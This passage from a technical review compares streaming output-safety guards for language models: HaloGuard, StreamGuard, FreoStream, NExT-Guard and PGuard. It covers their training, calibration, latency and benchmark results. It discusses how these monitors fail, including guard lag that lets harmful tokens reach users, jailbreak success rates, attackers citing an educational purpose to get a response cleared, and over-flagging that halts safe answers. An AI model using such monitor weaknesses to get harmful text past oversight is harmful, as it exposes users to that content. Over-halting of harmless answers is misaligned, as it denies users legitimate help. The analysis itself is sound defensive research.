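False alarms fell sharply on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which both contain many safe answers to alarming requests. This fits the explanation that the guard had been reacting to prompts. On WildGuardTest, false alarms fell from about 198 to 69, but the guard didn't get better at recognising harmful responses. It missed about 85 of 282, up from about 81.

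Across all six benchmarks, the released guard still flags 14.3% of safe responses and misses 19.5% of harmful ones. As with SentGuard, everyday traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the test sets do.

HaloGuard's average F1 is level with that of the best finished-output versions of Qwen3Guard, which have 5 to 10 times as many parameters. That tie depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard scores 81.7 and no other guard in the comparison exceeds 71. Without SafeRLHF, HaloGuard averages 84.0, against 86.3 for the 4-billion-parameter finished-output Qwen3Guard, and HaloGuard's lead over the best streaming Qwen3Guard shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.4. These are still good results for such a small guard, but they don't show that it has closed the gap between streaming and finished-output guards.

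### The benchmarks also guided the training

Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying many combinations on the same six benchmarks they used to report results. To check how much this raised the scores, they split each benchmark in half, chose thresholds on one half and scored the guard on the other. The average F1 fell from 83.6 to 83.3. This small difference is believable because tuning only two thresholds on more than 12,000 responses allows little overfitting.

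The training data is a bigger concern. The developers collected some of the first version's errors from these benchmarks, then wrote the corrective responses to fix those types of error. Both halves of each benchmark contributed to that process, so splitting them later can't reveal how much the guard benefited. Lenin and colleagues blocked exact copies of benchmark responses and screened for near-duplicates, which should prevent simple memorisation. But training on the types of error found in these benchmarks can still raise the guard's scores on them, so the rise of 10.8 points probably includes some improvement that wouldn't carry over to a new benchmark.

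The multilingual version's results don't establish whether it judges the response or the prompt. Its F1 rose from 64.9 to 83.1 on a benchmark in 17 languages, but its developers again built the corrective data from failures on that benchmark. Its main training set has only whole-response labels, so training treats every unsafe response in it as harmful from the first token, which also encouraged the English guard to judge the prompt. Lenin and colleagues report no matched-pair test in other languages.

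The matched pairs have a related weakness because the same process produced them and the corrective data. Lenin and colleagues set the pairs aside before generating that data, and the two share no prompts, but they warn that the pairs still favour a guard trained on it. All of HaloGuard's results come from its developers, who took most of the other guards' scores from published reports. An independent team could learn more by testing the released guard on new pairs written by people, and by recording the false alarms on the safe twins and the distance from each onset to the halt.

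### A check that takes 0.37 milliseconds, or 23.7

Lenin and colleagues report that the guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 responses at once on an H100, a graphics card for data centres. They get this figure by dividing the 23.7 milliseconds the guard takes to process one new token from each response by 64. The guard therefore processes about 2,700 tokens a second across all the responses, but each response waits 23.7 milliseconds for its next score, so the guard checks it at about 42 tokens a second.

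A step takes 22.2 milliseconds, or about 45 tokens a second, even with only one response to monitor, so sharing the card is not the main cause of the delay. Most of that time is spent starting the many small operations that make up a step, which is why a step with 64 responses takes only 6.7% longer.

A model that writes v tokens a second will outrun the guard if v is above 42. If the operator shows text immediately, the number of unchecked tokens after the model has written n is roughly

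n × (1 − 42/v).

When the model writes 50 tokens a second, the guard is about 95 tokens behind by the end of a 600-token response. If the harm begins at token 100 and the guard detects it at token 120, the guard finishes checking that token after 2.84 seconds. The model has written 142 tokens by then, so the user has received 42 tokens since the harm began, instead of 20. If the harm begins at token 500 and the guard detects it at token 520, the alarm comes after 12.3 seconds, when the user already has the whole response because the model finished at 12 seconds. Holding text back until the guard has checked it prevents this, but slows the response to 42 tokens a second.

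The operator could also send tokens to the guard in small groups. If a group of three took about as long as a single token, the guard could check around 127 tokens a second and still produce a score for each one. The first token in each group would wait 0.04 seconds for the other two at 50 tokens a second. Since 64 tokens from different responses take hardly longer than one, a few tokens from the same response probably wouldn't take much longer either, but Lenin and colleagues don't report a test of this.

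Reading tokens in groups is different from reporting fewer scores. *PGuard* describes sampled scoring, an option in which its guard gives a score only at intervals, on the grounds that harm usually shows in phrases or passages. Versions of PGuard that track the sequence still update their internal state at every token. Skipping scores would barely speed up HaloGuard, because reading each token takes nearly all the time and the final linear layer is tiny.

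Lenin and colleagues did not use CUDA graphs, a technique that launches a series of graphics-card operations together, but they expect it would make single-response checks substantially faster. Cutting the time for a check from 23.7 to below 20 milliseconds would be enough to keep up with a model writing 50 tokens a second.

Long responses could take longer to check than these measurements suggest. The guard was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so for anything longer it scores one window from the start of the response and another from the end, and uses the higher score where they overlap. This prevents an attacker from hiding harmful text behind a long harmless passage. During streaming, the end moves as the response grows, so the guard would have to either reread part of the response each time the second window moves or wait until the response is complete. The timing tests only went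 up to about 1,536 tokens of total input, so they don't include that work.

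## StreamGuard and predicting harm before it appears

Lenin and colleagues count it as an error when a guard halts a harmless opening because of the prompt. Kavumba and colleagues take a different view with StreamGuard, an external guard they introduced in April 2026 that estimates how likely a response is to become harmful and halts it once that estimate is high enough.

Their example is a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that waits for harmful content to appear should label this text safe, because it contains no instructions yet. A forecasting guard should give it a high score if most of the likely endings are harmful. Halting here would prevent all exposure to harmful content, but would also cut off any response that was about to turn into a refusal.

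### Scoring a prefix by its likely endings

StreamGuard's training target for a prefix is the expected harmfulness of the finished response:

V(prompt, prefix) = the average of the judge's score over the likely continuations.

The judge is another classifier, which scores a completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Nobody can list every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the average from a sample:

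1. They cut a training response after some token.
2. Four models each write four continuations of the prefix. Two are Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two are Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.
3. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scores all 16 completed responses.
4. The mean of the 16 scores becomes the target for that prefix.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the response begins "Older cars have a weak point at the top of the door. To reach it, you". Of ten sampled continuations, seven explain how to break in and three recommend a locksmith. If the judge scores the harmful ones 1 and the others 0, the target is the average, 0.7, although the prefix contains nothing harmful. The target stays at 0.7 even if the original training response ended safely.

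The guard turns the hidden state at each token into a score p. If v is the target, the loss is

−v ln p − (1 − v) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = v. For a target of 0.7, a score of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.61, while an overconfident 0.99 gives 1.39. At the last token, the target is simply the label of the completed response.

StreamGuard's target rises as safe endings become less likely, so nobody has to mark where the harm begins. Qwen also samples continuations, but it uses them to find that single point, whereas StreamGuard uses the average across them.

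Anthropic's first output classifier also didn't require training data that marked where harm began. But each training response had only one ending, so a prefix with a 0.7 chance of leading to harm got a label of 0 or 1. Averaging the labels from 16 independent endings would typically give an estimate within about 0.11 of the true probability.

The extra precision requires a lot of computation. Sampling 16 continuations at every token of a 400-token response would take 6,400 continuations. Kavumba and colleagues therefore label the beginning of long responses densely and the rest more sparsely. When they labelled only about every eighth token throughout, which would take 800 continuations in this example, the average F1 on responses stayed at 81.9.

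### What a perfectly calibrated forecast would guarantee

A forecast like this could in principle limit wrongful halts, however long the response is. The following derivation is not in Kavumba and colleagues' paper.

Let H be 1 if a response would turn out harmful when allowed to finish, and 0 otherwise. A perfectly calibrated forecast gives the true probability of harm after each token:

p_t = P(H = 1, given the prompt and the first t tokens).

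The next token can raise or lower this forecast, but the average of its possible next values always equals its current value. A forecast of 0.7, for example, might rise to 0.9 half the time and fall to 0.5 the other half. If it rose on average, 0.7 would have been too low. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, and *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (2026) uses the concept to study how language models generate text.

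The optional stopping theorem extends this property to a sequence that stops partway, provided that the stopping rule uses only what has happened so far. The rule "halt at the first t for which p_t ≥ 0.9" meets that condition. At each halt, the probability of a harmful ending is at least 0.9, so over all streams

P(halted and H = 1) ≥ 0.9 × P(halted).

At least 90% of the halted streams would therefore have become harmful. These cannot outnumber all the streams that would have become harmful, so if 0.1% of traffic is harmful,

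P(halted) ≤ 0.001/0.9, or about 0.11%.

In a million responses, of which 1,000 would become harmful, the guard would halt at most 1,111, and at most 111 of those would have ended safely. These limits don't depend on response length. An ordinary guard raises more false alarms as it makes more checks, but a perfect forecast reaches 0.9 on safe responses only as often as prefixes with that score really do end safely.

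The guarantee does not cover how early the guard catches harm. If the finished text determines whether a response is harmful, the forecast must reach 1 by the last token of every harmful response. The guard would therefore catch them all, but possibly only at the end.

It also requires more than the usual calibration, which pools all prefixes with similar scores. Suppose a guard gives a score of about 0.98 to 500 prefixes in each of ten harmful responses, and to just one prefix in each of 90 safe ones. About 98% of these high-scoring prefixes belong to harmful responses, so the guard looks well calibrated. But it halts all 100 responses, and only ten of those halts are correct.

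### Why real guards may not meet it

Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a training set that is half harmful. A score of 0.9 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1, so prefixes with that score are nine times as common among harmful responses as among safe ones. If live traffic contains one harmful response for every 999 safe ones, and harmful and safe responses each look the same as in training, the odds become 9 to 999. The chance of harm is then about 0.9%, and a prefix would need a score of about 0.9999 for that chance to reach 90%.

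On the half-harmful set, the guarantee still allows the guard to halt up to 11% of safe responses, because 55 wrongful halts out of 555 is under 10%. At the same rate, the guard would wrongly halt about 110,000 of a million live responses instead of 111.

StreamGuard's sampling avoids part of this problem. If 5% of a prefix's continuations are harmful, its target is 0.05 regardless of how many harmful responses the dataset contains. But the guard has to score new prefixes by their resemblance to its training prefixes, which came from safety datasets such as WildGuard and BeaverTails. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from such prompts. The prompt therefore strongly predicts the target, which could encourage the shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found in their guard.

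The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. A deployed model with better safety training than Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 may refuse after prefixes that those models usually continue harmfully, which would make the forecast too high. Kavumba and colleagues' tests show some of this dependence. In their timing test, a guard trained only on continuations from the smaller Llama model missed 4.6% of harmful responses, while one trained only on continuations from the smaller Qwen model missed 7.8%. The target also uses Qwen3Guard's definition of harm, which in strict mode includes controversial text.

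Kavumba and colleagues don't report how often a given StreamGuard score leads to a harmful ending. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine older guards and found that they tended to be overconfident, with significant miscalibration under jailbreak attacks. A formal guarantee can also fail when a monitor has to estimate the quantities the guarantee depends on. Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor that uses sequential hypothesis testing to limit false alarms. When it checked a Mistral model's answers to mathematics problems, its false alarm rate exceeded the limit at both the 5% and 10% settings.

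An operator could check the guarantee by having the model finish a random sample of halted responses without showing users the results. If far fewer than 90% turn out harmful, the scores are too high for that traffic. The operator could then set the threshold from the peak scores of safe live responses, as Schirmer and colleagues do. This limits wrongful halts even if the scores aren't true probabilities.

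StreamGuard's default rule is also looser than the one in the derivation. It halts generation after two consecutive scores above 0.5, so up to half of the halts could be wrongful even if the forecasts were perfect.

### StreamGuard catches more, but not clearly sooner

Kavumba and colleagues compared their largest guard, built on Llama 3, with the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode:

| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | StreamGuard, 8 billion |
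|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on prompts (seven test sets) | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| Average F1 on responses (six test sets) | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Recall in the timing test | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| Flagged by the end of the marked sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged later | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Safe XSTest responses flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 harmful answers in the timing test, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. Their false positive rates on XSTest were similar, which suggests that StreamGuard didn't catch more harmful answers just by flagging more answers of every kind.

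The gain in F1 on responses is less even. About half of the gain comes from SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scores 4.6 points higher, though it scores 1.7 points lower on HarmBench. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream tie at 81.0. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks finished outputs scores 83.6, higher than the largest StreamGuard, which is the same size.

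The two guards also have different base models and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting. A StreamGuard built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters allows a closer comparison because it has the same base family and size as the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, though the training data still differed. This StreamGuard missed 4.7% of the harmful answers, compared with 9.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and flagged almost the same share of safe XSTest responses (7.2% and 7.1%). Its F1 was 0.6 points higher on responses but 2.4 points lower on prompts.

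That smaller guard learned from targets that Kavumba and colleagues had prepared for Llama's vocabulary. They could reuse the targets because each one belongs to a piece of text, not to a numbered token. The method also worked on Google's Gemma 3. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma version had an F1 of 81.3 on responses and missed 3.5% of harmful answers, both better than the Llama version of the same size. A 0.3-billion-parameter Gemma version missed only 4.8% of harmful answers, but it flagged 11.6% of safe XSTest responses.

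The method for combining the 16 scores into one target affects how readily the guard halts. Replacing the mean with the maximum gives a prefix a high target if any sampled ending is harmful, so the prefix in the locked-car example would get 1 instead of 0.7. Using the maximum reduced misses from 4.9% to 3.8% but raised false positives on XSTest from 4.5% to 6.8%, and the average F1 on responses fell to 79.0. Using the minimum, which would give that prefix a target of 0, raised misses to 8.6% and late flags from 2.5% to 9.0%.

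These results don't show that StreamGuard gives earlier warnings than Qwen3Guard-Stream. Of the harmful answers it caught, each guard flagged about 97% by the end of the marked sentence. The test also counts premature halts as on time. A more informative test would set both guards to the same false alarm rate and count the tokens between the onset of harm and the alarm. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured this delay for Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful responses from the same collection. The median was 7 tokens with a 5% limit on false alarms and 17 with a 1% limit, but the comparison doesn't include StreamGuard.

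Some failures may simply be hard to predict. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* trained probes to warn of repetition loops and allowed false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop, among the looping responses that set one off:

| Model | Probe | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 25% |
| Llama | 59% | 34% |
| Mistral | 26% | 17% |

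On Mistral, the median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began. The signs of a coming loop may be weak or absent in that model, and the same could be true of some harmful responses. If a model is equally likely to comply or refuse until it picks a particular word, no guard can predict the outcome before that word.

StreamGuard keeps up with fast models. On an H100, its largest version takes 9.5 milliseconds per token, slightly less than the 9.8 milliseconds an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to write one. The 1-billion-parameter version takes 3.2 milliseconds. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that StreamGuard finishes checking each token before the next one goes out, although the largest version's 0.3-millisecond lead over the Llama model leaves little margin on a busy server.

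### FreoStream uses predictions to prevent halts

StreamGuard uses its forecast to decide when to halt a response. *FreoStream*, from June 2026, uses predictions to cancel halts that look mistaken. In its example, a streaming guard might stop an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

A version of Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters first checks every token. When it flags one, a verifier summarises what the response will probably say next and reasons about whether the whole response would be safe. The system halts the response only if the verifier also finds it unsafe. The verifier is the same model with an adapter, a set of extra weights trained for this task. GPT-4o wrote the predictions and reasoning for the verifier's 6,240 training examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped remove predictions that didn't match the real continuation.

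The researchers also trained the base guard further to resist jailbreaks. They compute one update from the reasoning examples and another from token-level safety labels, then keep only the part of the reasoning update that lies along the safety update:

g_new = g_safety + c · g_safety = (1 + c) · g_safety.

The number c measures how closely the two updates agree. The formula only rescales each training step, or reverses it if c is below −1. The improvement could therefore come largely from extra training on labels from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The paper has no comparison with ordinary training on those labels.

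The table gives averages over four sets of sensitive but harmless requests and four types of jailbreak, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 writing the responses.

| Guard | Harmless requests refused, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Harmless requests refused, DeepSeek-R1 | Successful attacks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 28.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 11.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
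| FreoStream without the verifier | 28.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% | 6.5% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.4% |

The verifier accounts for nearly all of the drop in refusals, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded only half a percentage point more often with it. On DeepSeek-R1, attacks succeeded slightly less often with the verifier. Because the verifier can only cancel halts, it shouldn't reduce successful attacks, so differences this small are probably noise.

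The attack results may overstate how well FreoStream works, because its training data included two of the four jailbreak methods and drew on the same collection of harmful requests as the tests. It still reduced attack success for the two methods that were not in its training data. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 4.0% to 2.3% for one and from 36.3% to 27.4% for the other.

In one case the researchers present as a success, a user asked for a step-by-step guide to constructing a hypothetical fraud scenario for educational purposes. The base guard flagged the answer, and the verifier cleared it because of the educational purpose. Clearing it may have been right, but attackers often claim an educational purpose too.

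FreoStream needs a second small model in memory and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning for each check. The researchers report little extra time overall because the verifier works while the response continues. But if a verdict takes 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, a model writing 50 tokens a second will produce another 100 tokens before the verdict arrives. The paper doesn't report how much harmful text reaches users during these checks. An operator could hold that text back, but users would notice a pause after each flag, including the mistaken ones.

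### Halting text that is still harmless

The main objection to forecasting is that it penalises users for text that hasn't appeared. If a guard correctly forecasts a 0.7 probability of harm for each of 100 streams and halts them all, 30 users lose a safe answer. The forecast also depends on the request, so a nurse asking about overdose thresholds could lose a harmless explanation because similar requests often lead to harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues avoid this in principle by labelling only what the response contains. Halting at the onset of harm also lets an operator point to the offending passage instead of only a probability.

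Kavumba and colleagues argue for halting early because waiting exposes users to harm if the operator shows text immediately. In the same 100 streams, waiting would let the 30 safe answers finish, but users in the other 70 would each receive perhaps 20 harmful tokens.

Which is worse depends on the harm. Let a be the damage from the text a user would receive before a later halt, and b the loss from cutting off a safe answer. Halting now is better when p × a > (1 − p) × b, or

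p > b/(a + b).

If the exposure and the lost answer are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if the exposure is nine times as bad, and rises to 0.9 if the lost answer is nine times as bad. A sentence encouraging self-harm can do damage at once, which supports a low threshold. The first 20 tokens of a long synthesis procedure may be of little use to anyone, so there is less reason to halt before they appear.

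The operator also partly controls how much harmful text users see. Holding back the latest 20 tokens would keep all the harmful text in this example off the screen without halting any response early, and would delay the text by 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The case for forecasting is stronger when the harm becomes recognisable only after several hundred tokens, because a buffer long enough to contain it would make every user wait much longer.

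## NExT-Guard and PGuard, which reuse a model's hidden states

StreamGuard's training targets take 16 sampled endings per prefix, and Qwen's onset labels also require many samples. In March 2026, Fang and colleagues argued that a streaming guard needs neither. Their method, NExT-Guard, rests on the claim that a guard trained only on complete responses already represents risk at each token in its hidden states, so the operator only has to find where in those states the risk is represented.

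Alibaba's PGuard also reads hidden states, but it uses a small trained classifier to interpret them. When PGuard's developers tested NExT-Guard, it performed far worse than its own developers had reported.

### Choosing features without token labels

A single number in a hidden state rarely means much by itself, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. If h is the hidden state, the new list is

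z = TopK(W · (h − b)).

W and b are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct h from z as closely as possible. Because so few entries are nonzero, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for something that recurs in text, often something people can recognise. NExT-Guard uses autoencoders that other researchers have trained and published for open models.

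To find the features that indicate harm, Fang and colleagues take complete texts labelled safe or unsafe from existing safety datasets. They give each feature the score

s = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe),

where μ is the feature's average activity in each group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose one feature averages 2.0 on unsafe text and 0.1 on safe text, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. Its score is 1.9/0.8, or about 2.4. Another averages 5.0 and 0.5, but only because of a few extreme spikes, so its standard deviations are 9.0 and 1.0. It scores 0.45 despite the larger difference in averages. The formula therefore favours features that respond to unsafe text consistently.

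During generation, the guard computes the chosen features at each new token and intervenes when they indicate harm. Each feature has a value at every token, so the guard can locate harm within a response even though the labels covered only complete texts. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because the model needs no further training, but someone still has to train the autoencoder, and the operator needs labelled text to choose the features.

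Performance depends heavily on which layer the method uses. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 of an 8-billion-parameter model raised F1 by about 20 points on average, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. Safety training seems to matter less. Fang and colleagues tried the method on the finished-output version of Qwen3Guard and on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model without guard training. The ordinary model still reached an F1 of 80 to 85 on three sets of responses. Much of the information about risk must therefore come from the model's general training, which is a somewhat different claim from the original one. An operator could also apply the method directly to the model writing the response.

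NExT-Guard may not need its autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary methods such as logistic regression on 113 datasets, and found no consistent advantage for the features. These results suggest that a simple probe on the same layer would be a good comparison for NExT-Guard, although the tests did not involve streaming.

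### Interventions near the marked onset

Fang and colleagues also ran NExT-Guard on the 300 responses in which people had marked the first explicitly harmful token. It usually intervened close to that token, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often halted well before it.

The harm in these responses is easy to locate, which suits a guard built on recognisable concepts. The test is weak evidence of how the guard would handle a procedure whose steps become dangerous only in combination, where people would also disagree about when the harm begins. The definition of onset may also favour NExT-Guard. Qwen's training labels mark where a judge considers the text unsafe, which can be before the first explicitly harmful token, so some of Qwen3Guard-Stream's early halts may be correct by its own standard.

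The test reports positions as a share of each response's length, so it doesn't show how many tokens could reach the user during a lag. A lag of 5% is 5 tokens in a 100-token response and 30 tokens in a 600-token one. All 300 responses contain harm, so the test doesn't measure how often NExT-Guard would halt a safe one.

### Why a later test scored NExT-Guard so low

Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard outperforms both finished-output and streaming guards that learned from labels. In *PGuard*, it has the lowest average F1 on responses of any guard tested, at 0.634. The average hides a wide range:

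| Response test set | In NExT-Guard's original tests? | NExT-Guard's F1 in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard's own test set | no | 0.849 |
| SafeRLHF | yes | 0.800 |
| Aegis 2.0 | yes | 0.779 |
| BeaverTails | yes | 0.766 |
| FineHarm | no | 0.745 |
| S-Eval | no | 0.546 |
| WildGuardMix | no | 0.404 |
| XSTest | no | 0.179 |

In the later test, NExT-Guard averages 0.782 on the three sets that both teams used, slightly below the 0.80 to 0.85 that Fang and colleagues found with the same underlying model, Qwen3-8B. It averages 0.545 on the other five, so most of the apparent conflict comes from responses that the original tests didn't include.

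The Streaming Content Monitor's SafeRLHF scores differ greatly between the two tests, which suggests that even the shared datasets aren't fully comparable. In another test, by Yu and colleagues, seven models had F1 scores between 0.863 and 0.932 on SafeRLHF, close to those *PGuard* reports for the established guards. NExT-Guard's score in the low 0.80s would be impressive on the version Fang and colleagues used, but every other guard scored higher on the version in *PGuard*.

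The very low XSTest score reflects false alarms, since NExT-Guard flagged 58.4% of the safe responses. If about 6% of the responses are harmful, a guard with that false positive rate would have an F1 of only 0.18 even if it caught every harmful one, compared with 0.11 for a guard that flagged everything.

Lin, Wu and colleagues calibrated NExT-Guard themselves because they found no official settings, and a poor choice of threshold could explain some of the false alarms. The guard flagged only 0.43% of responses to the everyday requests in Alpaca, so the threshold was not too low for ordinary text. But it flagged 29.9% of safe responses to the requests in OR-Bench, which are harmless but often refused. This suggests that some features track alarming subjects instead of harm. A feature for drugs, for example, would get a high selection score if the unsafe texts discussed drugs much more often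 than the safe ones.

The underlying model could also matter, because Lin, Wu and colleagues used the ordinary Qwen3-8B, while the original claim is about models already trained as guards. A trained guard may have learned to distinguish advice on preventing an overdose from encouragement to take one. Fang and colleagues found similar trends in the two models, but only on the three shared sets, which are a weaker test of that distinction. Running NExT-Guard on the finished-output Qwen3Guard, with its developers' settings, on XSTest would show how much of the gap comes from the model and the threshold.

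Long responses probably make false alarms more common. NExT-Guard flagged 18.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are short, and a long response gives it many more chances to react to a single word. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of streaming probes that act on the highest token score. Its own probe requires several stretches of text to support a harmful verdict. The paper did not test NExT-Guard, so this is only a possible explanation for that guard's false alarms. PGuard's developers addressed the same weakness by giving some versions of their guard a memory.

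### How PGuard reads several layers

Like Anthropic's probes, PGuard is a native guard and leaves the model that writes the response unchanged. But it reads three layers instead of all of them and weights them differently at each token.

The developers first train the weighting on a larger group of candidate layers and keep the three that prove most useful. For each of these layers, the module multiplies the hidden state h_i by learned weights w to get a score, s_i = w · h_i. It then turns the scores into shares:

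g_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3)).

If the scores at one token are 1, 2 and 0, the shares are 24%, 67% and 9%. The module adds the three hidden states in those proportions to get one combined list, x_t. The shares may be quite different at the next token, which lets the guard use whichever layer represents the risk most clearly at that point.

The stateless version classifies x_t directly and keeps nothing for the next token. It still has some access to earlier text, because each hidden state depends on the whole prefix. But the model computes those states to predict the next token, so they may not preserve everything a guard needs. *Speculative Probing* (2026) likewise found that, in some settings, probes on the last token's hidden state perform worse than classifiers that read a whole sequence.

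The moving-average version uses the same kind of average as Anthropic's system, but applies it to the hidden states instead of the scores. It keeps several averages, each with its own memory length λ, which gives the newest token a weight of

α = 1 − e^(−1/λ).

Ten tokens after the text changes character, an average with λ = 4 has moved about 92% of the way to its new value, while one with λ = 64 has moved only 14%. The short average therefore follows the current sentence, and the long one summarises much of the earlier text. An attention layer then weights each average and the current token. Because PGuard averages hidden states before classification, its classifier may recognise combinations of earlier and current text. Averaging scores after classification can only smooth them.

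The recurrent version uses a gated recurrent unit, a small network that carries a state c from one token to the next:

c_t = (1 − u_t) · c_(t−1) + u_t · ĉ_t.

Here ĉ_t is a proposed new state, and u_t sets how far the current state moves toward it. If one number in the state is 0.8 and the network proposes 0.1, the number falls to 0.73 when u_t = 0.1 and to 0.17 when u_t = 0.9. The network computes u_t from the current token and the previous state, so it can learn to keep evidence of danger through a harmless sentence, whereas a moving average discounts past values at a fixed rate. The recurrent state starts from a summary of the user's prompt.

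### Labels for segments

PGuard's text training data has about 229,000 examples, more than two thirds of which Alibaba annotated itself. Annotation divides each example into segments and labels each one. If a response gives two passages of safe background and then a dangerous instruction, the first two segments are labeled safe and the third unsafe. Training computes the loss only at selected positions near the end of each segment, where the guard has seen enough of the segment to judge it.

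This takes less work than labelling every token, and it avoids FineHarm's problem of deciding whether "address" is harmful in the middle of a sentence. It also shows the guard where a response changes, which a single label for the whole response cannot do. But training never directly corrects the scores in the middle of a segment, and the guard can halt a response because of one of those scores.

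The classifier gives a separate probability for each of 29 kinds of harm and flags a token if any probability reaches the threshold for that harm. For the moving-average version on Qwen3-8B, the thresholds for responses range from 0.10 for unauthorised legal advice to 0.69 for commercial secrets. An operator can therefore be stricter about some subjects than others without retraining the guard.

### Memory improves the scores on responses

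Both versions with memory had a higher average F1 on responses than the stateless version on all four models that Lin, Wu and colleagues tested:

| Model writing the response | Stateless | Moving averages | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.815 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.819 | 0.839 | 0.857 |

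On Qwen3-8B, the stateless version reads different layers from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three versions read the same layers, and memory still adds 3.8 to 6.5 points. It is less clear whether moving averages or a recurrent state works better. The stateless version did best at recognising dangerous requests about cybersecurity and weapons on Qwen3.5-9B, so memory seems to help mainly with responses.

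The moving-average version on Qwen3-8B scores 0.858, compared with 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, an external guard built on the same model. Like the gap between the two versions of Qwen3Guard, this lead depends almost entirely on S-Eval and Qwen3Guard's own test set. On the other six sets, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores higher, 0.867 to 0.848.

This version of PGuard also raises false alarms at more than twice Qwen3Guard-Stream's rate on all three datasets, flagging 2.4% of safe responses on XSTest, 6.5% on OR-Bench and 4.4% on WildChat. Halting more than one in 25 everyday chat responses would be too much for most services, even if some of the flagged WildChat responses deserved it.

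Memory makes the verdicts steadier. With moving averages, about 93% of the flagged S-Eval responses had a run of at least 50 consecutive scores above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% of those flagged by the stateless versions. This gives some support to the claim by Yu and colleagues that judging each token separately produces unstable decisions. However, a moving average changes slowly, so mistaken high scores can also last longer.

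### What the 86.3% measures

Lin, Wu and colleagues also replayed the scores of PGuard's versions with memory to see when each response's score first crossed a threshold. Of the unsafe responses that the guard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their length and 92.3% within the first 20%.

The figure leaves out the harmful responses that PGuard missed. If PGuard caught 85% of harmful responses, for example, it would have flagged only about 73% of all harmful responses within their first tenth. Like the Streaming Content Monitor's 18%, the figure is measured from the start of the response, so it doesn't show whether harm had begun when PGuard flagged the response, and PGuard may sometimes have reacted to the prompt. Running PGuard on the 300 responses that Fang and colleagues marked would test its timing better.

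The replay used a score at every token, whereas the F1 results come from scoring only every tenth token. Sampling delays a harmful token's score by at most nine tokens, or 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The delay hardly matters in a long response, but the first tenth of a 60-token answer ends before the guard produces its first score.

### Where the 0.82 to 2.26% goes

PGuard's classifier is tiny compared with the model it guards, so arithmetic accounts for only part of the delay it adds. As with HaloGuard 2.0, starting many small operations on the GPU can take longer than running them. If the CPU has to wait for a risk score before sending the GPU more work, this delays every response in the batch.

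To reduce these delays, the developers merged the output layers for nine groups of harm, which cut 18 matrix multiplications to two. They also moved scores off the graphics card while the model kept running, and skipped scoring at tokens that didn't need it. Processing prompts caused most of the remaining delay, because updating an average one token at a time doesn't use the card's ability to process many tokens together. Each moving average is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the guard can compute a whole chunk of a prompt at once. The recurrent version can't do this because each update depends on the last, so it summarises the prompt with a single attention step.

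The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters:

| Increase or loss | Stateless | Moving averages | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time to first token | 0.07–0.29% | 0.51–1.53% | 0.61–0.73% |
| Longer time for each later token | 0.99–1.30% | 2.31–2.40% | 1.32–1.79% |
| Loss of output throughput | 0.82–1.18% | 2.11–2.26% | 1.41–1.65% |

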